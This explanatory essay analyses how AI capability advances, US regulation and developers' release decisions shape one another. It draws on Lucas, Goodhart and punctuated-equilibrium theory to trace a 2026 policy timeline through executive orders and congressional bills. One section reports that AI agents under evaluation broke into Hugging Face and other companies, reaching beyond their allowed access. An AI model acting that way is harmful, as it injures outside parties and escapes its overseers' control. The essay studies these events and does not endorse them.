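# How AI Capability Progress, Regulation and Developers' Release Decisions Affect One Another

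## What makes the interaction reflexive

Advances in artificial intelligence (AI), government regulation and developers' release decisions affect one another. AI models can do more and more skilled work, governments have begun to write rules for them, and the companies that train the most capable models must decide who may use each new one, when, and on what terms. A government that learns of a new capability may regulate. A developer that faces or expects a rule may release its next model differently, which affects what the government can learn and perhaps how fast the technology advances.

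*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats this circular process as the co-evolution of AI development and regulation. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes it as a complex adaptive system, in which firms and institutions keep adjusting to each other and a single prominent failure may set off a cascade of regulation. Much of this literature argues that the links exist but does not measure how strong they are. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, for instance, lists how public scandals reshape developers' incentives as a question for future research.

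### The loop and its arrows

AI capability, governments (legislatures, regulators and public testing bodies) and developers form a loop. Governments react to what AI can do, and they influence developers through rules and the prospect of rules. Developers influence capability by deciding what to train and whether to use their own models in research. They also influence governments directly, by lobbying and by controlling much of what officials see.

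Suppose a developer releases a model that finds flaws in widely used software far faster than earlier models did. Outside testers publish their results, newspapers report them, and legislators draft a rule requiring any model that scores above a set level on a test of hacking skill to pass a government audit before its public release. The developer's next model would score above that level, so the developer offers it only to twenty vetted security firms, and its own engineers use it to write code for the model after that. Officials see fewer public results, and some conclude that progress has slowed. Meanwhile, the engineers finish the later model early. The next round therefore starts with more capable technology and a less informed government than if nobody had drafted the rule.

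### What counts as reflexive, and what does not

An interaction is reflexive when actors respond to what they observe or expect, and their responses change the thing they observe. Expectation alone can be enough, as *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) shows in a bargaining game between two players, Alice and Bob. A regulator picks the market rules that produce the fairest outcome given the available language models. In one example, four models are available and Alice releases a fifth. Under the existing rules she would use it and fairness would drop from 1.00 to 0.976, so the regulator switches to different rules, under which neither player uses the fifth model. The release changes the rules only because of how the model would have been used under the old ones. Across more than 50,000 such comparisons, the regulator's original choice stopped being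 the best one after 43% to 53% of releases. Legislatures don't recalculate fairness after every product launch, so these percentages don't carry over to real governments, but releases might still influence regulation in this way.

Regulators can respond to new technology without the interaction being reflexive. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, recounts how China issued rules for "deep synthesis" services, including labels for synthetic content, on November 25, 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT five days later. The rules soon looked dated, and China followed them with measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. This sequence shows a government catching up with technology. Calling it reflexive would require evidence that developers changed their products or release plans because of the Chinese rules, and that Chinese regulators then responded to those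 changes.

In ordinary compliance, a rule changes what a developer does without changing what the government later observes. For example, a developer may label synthetic images because a statute requires it. According to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), most governance frameworks assume this pattern, in which officials identify a risk, impose a control and expect the system to otherwise behave as before. The paper argues that regulation in fact alters incentives and flows of information, so a firm's compliance strategy can make a system that officials rated low-risk become high-risk without any technical change. This kind of compliance is part of the feedback loop. For instance, a developer can fully comply with a rule on released models by not releasing any, but doing so also changes what the regulator can see.

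Capability and regulation can also rise together because they share a cause. US state lawmakers introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, according to Neuillé, and models improved in the same year. Investment and public excitement could account for both, by funding better models and putting AI on legislators' agendas. If so, the models would have improved just as much without the bills. A simultaneous rise in capability and regulation is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop.

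### Older versions of the idea

The basic mechanism is much older than AI. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour of insolvency, rush to withdraw their savings, and so make it insolvent. He observed that predictions about human affairs become part of the situation people respond to, whereas predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts how later scholars rediscovered his idea under other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". Computer scientists now study a related mathematical concept called performative prediction.

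Prophecies about AI can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Developers who expect harsh rules may hide what their models can do, and officials who discover this may then write harsh rules. A warning that criminals will misuse a model may prompt safeguards that keep crime low, leading critics to call the warning exaggerated. Merton's definition starts from a false belief, but developers and regulators can affect one another even when their beliefs are true. A regulator may be right that a model can break into networks, and the regulator's response will still change how the developer handles its next model.

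Merton also suggested that removing a suspected cause can show which direction causation runs. White trade unionists of his day excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Merton replied that exclusion had made them strikebreakers, and noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers. Evidence of that quality is scarce for AI regulation.

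For a regulator, the practical trouble is that past data can mislead. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this argument against the economic models of his time, which had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ is policy, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a set of fixed numbers that capture how people behave. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data and then simulated other policies with it. Lucas objected that people decide in the light of the policy they expect, so $\theta$ moves when the policy rule does. He proposed instead

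$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t),$$

where $\lambda$ describes the policy rule and $\eta_t$ the random departures from it. The function $G$ is a policy reaction function: it links what a government observes to what it does. The critique itself is the change from $\theta$ to $\theta(\lambda)$.

His best-known example concerns inflation. In his simplified economy, output exceeds its normal level in proportion to the difference between actual and expected inflation. As long as average inflation holds steady, output is higher whenever inflation is higher, so a government may try to raise output by keeping inflation permanently higher. People come to expect the higher inflation, the difference averages zero again, and output returns to normal. The AI counterpart would be an official who studies years in which developers published test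 results freely, finds that those results track capability well, and attaches legal duties to them. The developers' willingness to publish was part of $\theta$, so it could change once the duties applied.

Lucas argued that outside observers have some hope of forecasting responses to a policy change when the government makes it openly and everyone understands it, but that a run of unannounced decisions leaves them guessing. A classified threshold, such as the one in US Executive Order 14409, also leaves outside analysts guessing. The analogy to AI is weaker in that Lucas's consumers and firms are many and small, and none of them expects to sway the government. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and each can reasonably expect its own next release to influence the rule it will face.

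Goodhart's law is a similar conclusion drawn from observation alone. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, looks back on the approach that the British monetary authorities adopted in 1971 and found troublesome to operate. His later account, available online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains that central banks trying to control inflation targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. He told a conference in Sydney that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", though he meant this as a throwaway line. The best-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for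 AI* (2020) calls this problem a fundamental challenge for AI, which relies so heavily on metrics.

Regulators often have little evidence of what a model can do except benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists ways in which a benchmark score can stop reflecting the ability it is meant to measure: training data that include the test items, selective reporting, and tuning to the preferences of the people who rate the answers. Commercial pressure mostly pushes scores up. A legal threshold would add pressure in the other direction, because a developer just above it would benefit from a lower score. *Goodhart's law* notes that authorities who have set a target may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. The law describes how a measure stops reflecting what it measured, but it does not cover changes in the thing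 being measured. In the loop between AI progress, regulation and release decisions, capability progress itself may also speed up or slow down.

The investor George Soros did much to popularize the word "reflexivity". In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, Soros (2014) distinguishes between thinking that seeks to understand the world (the cognitive function) and thinking that seeks to change it to one's advantage (the manipulative function). When both operate at once they interfere, because a belief partly produces the facts that should test it. For example, a company whose shares are overpriced can raise its earnings per share by issuing new shares at that price, which seems to justify the price. Similarly, a developer's public statement that its model is too dangerous to release may be an honest description of the model and may also shape the rules for every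 developer's models.

Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, defines reflexivity more narrowly. A thermostat has a goal, senses the temperature and acts on it, but he would not call it reflexive because its rule never changes and its environment is simple. Reflexive agents revise their model of how the world works, in an environment complex enough that their revisions may make the model worse. By that standard, a regulator who applied one fixed score threshold forever would be close to a thermostat, unlike one who changed the threshold after seeing developers find ways to stay below it.

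These writers disagree about how far people's behavior can be predicted, which matters for any attempt to model the loop. Lucas thought responses to a stable, well-understood rule were predictable in principle. Soros rejects the assumption of rational expectations behind that view, and holds that fallible people acting on one another produce an uncertainty that probabilities can't capture. Beinhocker agrees with Soros about the limits of knowledge but not about what they imply for science. He argues that every science studies regularities that hold for a time and under certain conditions, and that economics has many that last long enough to test. His position seems the most useful for AI policy. A relationship between rules and releases that has held for two years is worth testing, as long as nobody assumes it will survive the next law.

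### True and visible capability

In Lucas's equations the government reacts to the actual state of the economy, but AI regulators cannot react to true capability, which is what a developer's best model can do, whether or not anyone outside the company knows it. They can respond only to visible capability, which is what governments and the public can learn from releases, reports, tests and incidents. Officials may suspect that a company holds something stronger, but that suspicion also rests on the evidence that has reached them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the resulting circular problem. Regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do. They need this information to oversee developers, but they could compel developers to disclose it only if oversight were already in place.

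Developers can change visible capability in several ways without changing true capability. Staged release means giving successively larger groups access to a model. Segmentation means offering different versions or levels of access to different customers, countries or uses at the same time. Internal deployment means using a model in the developer's own work before, or without, releasing it. Concealment means withholding or distorting information about capability that a regulator would want, as distinct from ordinary commercial secrecy.

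*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. That would create an internal-public gap, the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best publicly available one, measured in months or benchmark points. A government can still be well informed when this gap is wide, because a developer can publish thorough test results for a model it has not released. Public information can also overstate a model's capability, for example when a benchmark score is inflated.

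### Balancing and reinforcing feedback

In balancing feedback, a change sets off responses that reduce it. For example, a run of harmful incidents leads a government to require longer testing, developers fix more faults before release, incidents become rarer, and demand for further rules fades. In reinforcing feedback, the responses enlarge the change. Suppose the rules make public release harder but don't cover internal use. A developer keeps its best model in-house and uses it for research, so it builds a stronger one sooner. Officials eventually learn of the stronger model and tighten the release rules, which gives the developer more reason to keep the next one in-house.

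Soros uses "negative feedback" more narrowly, for processes that bring people's views closer to reality, and "positive feedback" for those that drive them further away. A loop can balance in the broader sense while everyone in it stays misinformed. Both types of feedback may also operate at once, at different speeds. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* points out that the effects of regulation are often delayed and indirect, so a government may see incidents fall within months and learn only years later that it has pushed the riskiest work out of sight.

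### A delay on the day of a bill

If, on the morning a legislator introduces an AI bill, a developer announces that it will hold back a finished model for safety reasons, the timing alone is weak evidence that either caused the other. The company may have decided weeks earlier, before anyone there had heard of the bill. Or the company and the legislator may have responded independently to the same alarming test result. Even an early decision could have been a response to the bill, if the company expected it to be introduced.

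The delay is part of the loop only if the bill, or the prospect of it, led the developer to release the model later or on different terms than it otherwise would have. This can be true even if the developer's safety reasons are entirely sincere. If the test result alone would have justified a two-week delay and the bill stretched it to eight, only the extra six weeks are part of the loop. The delay must also change something that governments observe, whether by keeping the model's abilities out of public view or by giving the developer two months of internal use in which to build a better one. A government must then act differently because of that change. If the bill's sponsors never notice the delay and pass the text they would have passed anyway, the developer has responded to policy but has not affected it.

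## How capability advances prompt policy reactions

Governments can respond to an AI capability only once they know of it, and how they find out affects what they do. Lucas's policy reaction function $G$ took the state of the economy as its input. A rough version for AI, with the strictness of regulation as its output, would be

$$r_t = G(a_t, m_t, h_t, w_t, p_t) + \eta_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the strictness of the rules in period $t$. The inputs are developers' announcements about their own models ($a_t$), the results of independent tests ($m_t$), incidents ($h_t$), the progress of rival countries ($w_t$), and political conditions such as public opinion and party control ($p_t$). The term $\eta_t$ represents chance. True capability is not included separately because it affects the rules only through these inputs.

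There seems to be no published estimate of this function for AI, and a few dozen decisions by one government provide little data for estimating it. The equation still clarifies what it would mean for capability to cause a rule, which is that the rule would have been looser if announcements, tests and incidents had revealed weaker models while the politics stayed the same.

### Four triggers

A developer usually knows what its model can do before anyone else does, so its own announcement tends to be the first thing that prompts a policy reaction. Such announcements are hard to check, and officials can interpret the same one differently. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. That same week, the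 White House repeated its assessment that the companies' discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since replacing encryption takes years, but they would support different rules.

An independent test is more credible than the developer's own but usually slower, because the tester needs access to the model, which only the developer can give before release. Incidents can become known without the developer's permission, since victims may report them. But they are a poor measure of capability, because a mediocre model with weak safeguards can do more damage than a much stronger model that is well contained.

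Unlike the other triggers, a rival country's progress may lead to either tighter or looser regulation. Officials who learn that a domestic model can break into networks have a reason to restrict it, but if they learn that a foreign model can do the same, they may have a reason to restrict the domestic one less.

### What older theories predict about timing

Political scientists and scholars of technology had described how governments respond to new problems long before these models existed. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones (1993) argued that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes in bursts, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. In their account, a small group of specialists and officials controls an issue as long as the public has a favorable image of it. When that image worsens, critics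 take the issue to courts, legislatures or state regulators that the group doesn't control, and each new forum draws in more critics. In US nuclear power, one of their main cases, promoters controlled policy in the 1950s but had lost control by the 1970s.

A stripped-down version of the idea is

$$r_t - r_{t-1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |S_t| < C \\ \beta S_t & \text{if } |S_t| \ge C \end{cases}$$

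where $S_t$ is the pressure for change that has built up since the last change, $C$ is the political cost of acting at all, and $\beta$ is how strongly the government responds once it acts. The theory predicts bursts but not their dates. It also carries a warning about causes. Because $S_t$ accumulates, the event that finally pushes it past $C$ may be minor, and an observer who attributes the whole change to that event will overrate it.

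*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) defines "focusing events" as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. They matter most where an organized group already has a proposal. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil-spill law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. It passed one in August 1990, so even when a focusing event leads to a law, the law can take well over a year to pass.

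The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law can. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, argued that this happens because legal frameworks are based on a static view of technology and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. On this view, rules arrive late, and the lag grows as technology speeds up.

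Collingridge (1980) argued in *The Social Control of Technology* that society can easily change a technology early on but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Legislating faster would not solve this, because lawmakers would be acting before they knew the harms. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that later officials can easily reverse.

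These theories can all be true. Together they suggest that in 2026 there will be little policy activity for a long period, then a burst of it after some conspicuous event, when whoever can act alone will act quickly and Congress will act slowly.

### From Mythos Preview to the executive order

AI models kept improving during a quiet period in federal policy. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI three years before the article and brought in technology leaders to advise on next steps. Senator John Hickenlooper said of the result, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything." President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

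In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities that the company at first gave only to selected organizations. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says a "remarkable shift" in US policy began with this announcement. He writes that for months beforehand, Trump administration officials had dismissed national security risks from AI and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Afterwards, senior officials spoke of balancing innovation with safety and even considered mandatory licensing similar to the Food and Drug Administration's.

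In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* says the companies agreed because of pressure after Mythos. NIST already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those earlier agreements did not make the results public or cover every frontier developer.

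The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order with a 90-day government review of new models, but dropped the draft on May 21. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with a review window of up to 30 days. Advances in capability may explain why there was an order at all, but the shorter window more likely reflects the administration's dislike of burdens on industry, which the order's opening section expresses at length. Nothing in those twelve days suggested that models had become less dangerous.

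The administration also reacted that week by seeking the technology for its own use, a response that a measure of policy strictness alone would miss. On June 5 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, has three parts.

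Under section 3(a), agencies must develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn its own model's result without learning the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

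Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". These are organizations that get early access to a restricted model, usually to find and fix software flaws, and the government helps choose them.

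The 30 days therefore count back from release to trusted partners, and public release may come much later. A developer that planned to release a model to partners on September 1 could give the government access on August 2 at the earliest, and might release the model to the public in October or never. News coverage tends to miss this distinction. For example, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) places the window before public release. The order's timing lets officials see a model before its first outside users do, but because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer only three. If a company keeps a model for its own engineers, there is no partner release to count back from.

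Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This does not rule out blocking a model under other laws, because section 5 leaves intact any authority that agencies already have under them. Ten days later the administration used one such authority, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice took the model off the market. Bullock calls the decision a de facto licensing regime.

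Developers in the voluntary process also face the possibility of a compulsory one, whose conditions nobody has written down. That possibility may do more than the order's text to encourage participation. The lack of written conditions also makes it harder to predict how the government will react to capability advances.

### The August framework

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1. A White House official told The Next Web that they had met the deadline. Forlini, reporting on an August 4 meeting with companies, calls the document they reviewed a draft and says it was unclear whether it was final. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies attended.

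The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Negotiations were still under way in August over how the government will disclose results, which metrics it will apply and when the process will take effect. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Supporters answer that a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one that arrives years late. There is also a case for classifying the tests themselves, since developers could train their models for a published hacking benchmark and attackers could get ideas from it. There is less reason to classify procedural details, such as who may see the results and how long a review lasts.

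According to one report, the framework excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The framework's text isn't public, so outsiders can't confirm this. The order has no such exclusion, since Section 3(a) defines covered models by what they can do, however they are released. The timetable does fit open-weight models badly, because it counts back 30 days from release to trusted partners, and a developer that simply posts the parameters online has no such stage. Meta and Nvidia, which have both published open-weight models, attended the August meeting, but they also had other reasons to be there. The framework may contain an explicit exemption, or somebody may have inferred one from the timetable's poor fit.

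Trump set the framework's August 1 deadline on June 2, before anyone outside the companies knew that AI agents had broken into them. The break-ins therefore cannot explain why the framework was finished by August 1, although The Next Web writes that its timing was "not a coincidence" because they had happened in the preceding weeks at several companies. They could have changed the framework's contents, which remain secret, or made companies more willing to attend.

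### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and said the agents had been taking part in an internal evaluation of advanced hacking. Anthropic later confirmed that its models had reached three companies after an error gave them internet access.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits Birkland's definition closely because it was sudden, harmed an identifiable victim, and suggested that worse could follow. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report covered incidents within 15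 days. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day.

Yet the bill might not cover the event that seems to have prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the covered systems are ones that a company offers to others. The agents in July were in a test and used a model OpenAI had not released. Two days is very little time to write a bill, and this mismatch suggests that much of the text already existed. If so, the intrusion gave Lieu and Moran a reason to introduce their proposal but had little influence on its contents, as Birkland would expect when advocates already have a solution prepared.

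Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. The bill began before the intrusion as their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in early June. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it took seven weeks to go from the draft to the bill. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her to support the draft. Even the bill's provisions on incidents predate July, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "critical safety incident" as a defined term.

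Later proposals match the July events more closely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. A framework by Senator Maria Cantwell would require companies to report any loss of control over autonomous agents. The Mythos Preview announcement gave legislators reason to want tests of hacking ability, but the July break-ins are the more plausible reason they asked who is liable when an agent hacks a stranger on its own initiative.

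The intrusion's effect on the Senate is less certain. In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill for the most capable models. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes one version in which the commerce secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

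PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) links the push in Congress to executives' warnings about rogue agents and to rising voter anxiety. But Cruz, the chief Republican sponsor of the Senate effort, publicly said the talks concerned biological or nuclear threats. To concentrate on child safety, he had also cancelled a committee vote planned for before the August recess. The effort therefore began before September, and he slowed it at roughly the time of the break-ins. The break-ins probably added urgency to the September talks, but no public account from the negotiators shows how much.

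The urgency did not last. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, according to Cruz and Klobuchar in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The same day, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

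### Congress in December 2026

As of early December, Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The table lists the main proposals on frontier models.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
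|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23; in the House Homeland Security Committee | Companies keep a means of shutdown; Homeland Security can order its use |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23; Trahan has revised it without Obernolte formally on board | Independent audits and incident reports; emergency orders by the commerce secretary |
| Senate draft | Talks stalled on September 29 | Duty of care; power to block release |
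| American AI Security Act | Introduced November 10; in two House committees | Mandatory NSA review of 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| MONITOR Act | Newly introduced in the Senate | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside companies; power to block release |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to turning the executive order into law. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access before deployment and generally carry out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking.

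Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the recent bills. Evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time given how much models changed between April and December 2026. Hashim and colleagues also say that MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If they are right, government practice has moved well beyond the voluntary process described in section 3.

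The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They will still lack the 60 votes normally needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto, so any strict law will need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

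Some members hope to act before the new Congress convenes on January 3. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act. Obernolte and other House Republicans hope to pass their summer bill while they still have a majority, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). They are hurrying because the next majority may write something stricter. These legislators are responding to expected regulation, much as developers do.

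CNA reports that signatories to the executive branch's accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. These commitments are voluntary, and seven months after the order they will be the only federal commitments with deadlines for companies.

### When a rival's progress loosens the rules

Trump's main argument against stricter rules is competition with other countries. AP describes him as resisting anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical to that competition. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the underlying position the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that leadership in AI will bring military and economic power, that safety rules slow developers down, and that rivals will not slow down in return. On this view, each rule reduces a country's lead over its rivals, and a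 world in which a rival dominates AI would be less safe than one with lightly regulated AI at home. If all this holds, news of foreign progress should make a government regulate less.

Abiri argues that deregulation would not deliver what its advocates promise. On the promise of a lasting lead, he points out that the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from about 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that it makes little sense to give up lasting safety for such a brief advantage. He also doubts that deregulation speeds up innovation, since clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Finally, he argues that deregulation damages the security it is supposed to protect, by making tools for disinformation, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI more widely available. If every country follows the same reasoning, their relative positions stay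 the same and all of them face more danger.

Abiri's point about the shrinking gap is less decisive than it looks. A lead of a few months may not be worth much, but a few months of delay would erase it, which is what advocates of deregulation fear. His argument mostly succeeds unless a short lead can become permanent, for instance because the leader uses its models to build better ones faster than anyone can copy them. That possibility would strengthen the case for speed, but also the case for knowing what those models do. Both sides also tend to overlook the differences between kinds of regulation. A 30-day review before release slows a developer far less than a limit on training would, and hardly at all if its engineers can use the model during the review.

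There is little evidence that rivals' progress has loosened US rules. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and a week before that model alarmed US stock markets. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, so R1 cannot have been the trigger. Rivalry was a standing argument for the repeal rather than a response to a particular advance. Rivalry can also lead to stricter trade rules. The House leaders of both parties support adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defense bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A scandal over Nvidia's dealings gave that effort much of its momentum, but the chips matter because of worry about Chinese AI. A rival's progress may therefore lead to looser safety rules and stricter trade rules at the same time.

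### Did capability cause the reaction of 2026?

The July incidents cannot have caused the May agreements, the June order or the Great American AI Act draft, because all three came before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face. Incidents remain a plausible cause of the later proposals on liability and shutdown.

The contents of the June order also suggest that Mythos Preview prompted it. In March the White House had sent Congress a legislative framework that, according to AP's summary, concerned children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. The Congressional Research Service notes that the framework also recommended planning with industry for potential national security concerns, but this was not its main focus. By June the administration wanted a classified test of hacking ability. General anxiety about AI would have been at least as likely to lead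 to an order on jobs or children as to one on the particular skill that Anthropic had just announced. Together with Trahan's statement of her motives, this is the best evidence that a capability advance changed US policy in 2026. However, it comes from a single sequence of events in one country, and officials often describe their motives in flattering terms.

Electoral politics explains other parts of the record better. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question combines two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one afraid of rogue agents.

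The election's influence is clearest in the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas. On November 19, sixteen days after the Democrats' victory, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues find that none of the three leading bills would now override such laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The change came from the election rather than from a new model. Trahan no longer needed Obernolte's party for a House majority, and that party had made overriding state law a condition of its support.

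Publicity is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude, because Anthropic revealed the capability and created the publicity in the same announcement. Anthropic must have known something of the model's abilities before April, and Washington visibly shifted only afterwards, which suggests that capability has little effect until someone makes it known. But an exaggerated announcement might have produced the same sequence of events. To separate the effects of capability and publicity, a researcher would need cases such as a strong model that attracted little attention or a weak one that caused alarm. The NSA's benchmark could identify such cases, because it scores each model's hacking ability independently of press coverage. Since the scores are classified, only the government could compare them with its own reactions.

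## Game-theoretic models of regulation and release

A policy reaction function describes only how a government responds to announcements, tests and incidents, and takes those events as given. Developers control many of them, and a developer that can guess how officials will respond may choose what to release with that response in mind. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such situations, in which each side chooses while anticipating the other's choices.

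A game specifies the players, the order in which they move, what each knows when moving, and the payoff each receives from every combination of choices. Its solution is usually an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. When the players move in turn, one finds the equilibrium by working backwards from what the last player would do in each situation. Lucas argued that behavior depends on the policy rule. A game derives that dependence from what developers want, so it can be used to predict how they would respond to rules that nobody has tried, but those predictions may be wrong if the assumed payoffs are wrong.

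### A tax on harm, or a trial before release

The textbook remedy for a product that harms bystanders is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the producer for the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, examines whether such a tax would work for AI. The players in its game are a regulator, one developer and $N$ identical households. The regulator sets a policy, and the developer then sells its AI model either to everyone or to a limited number of trial users. Everyone sees any information about harm that the trial produces. The regulator then sets a new policy, and the developer sells the model widely or withdraws it.

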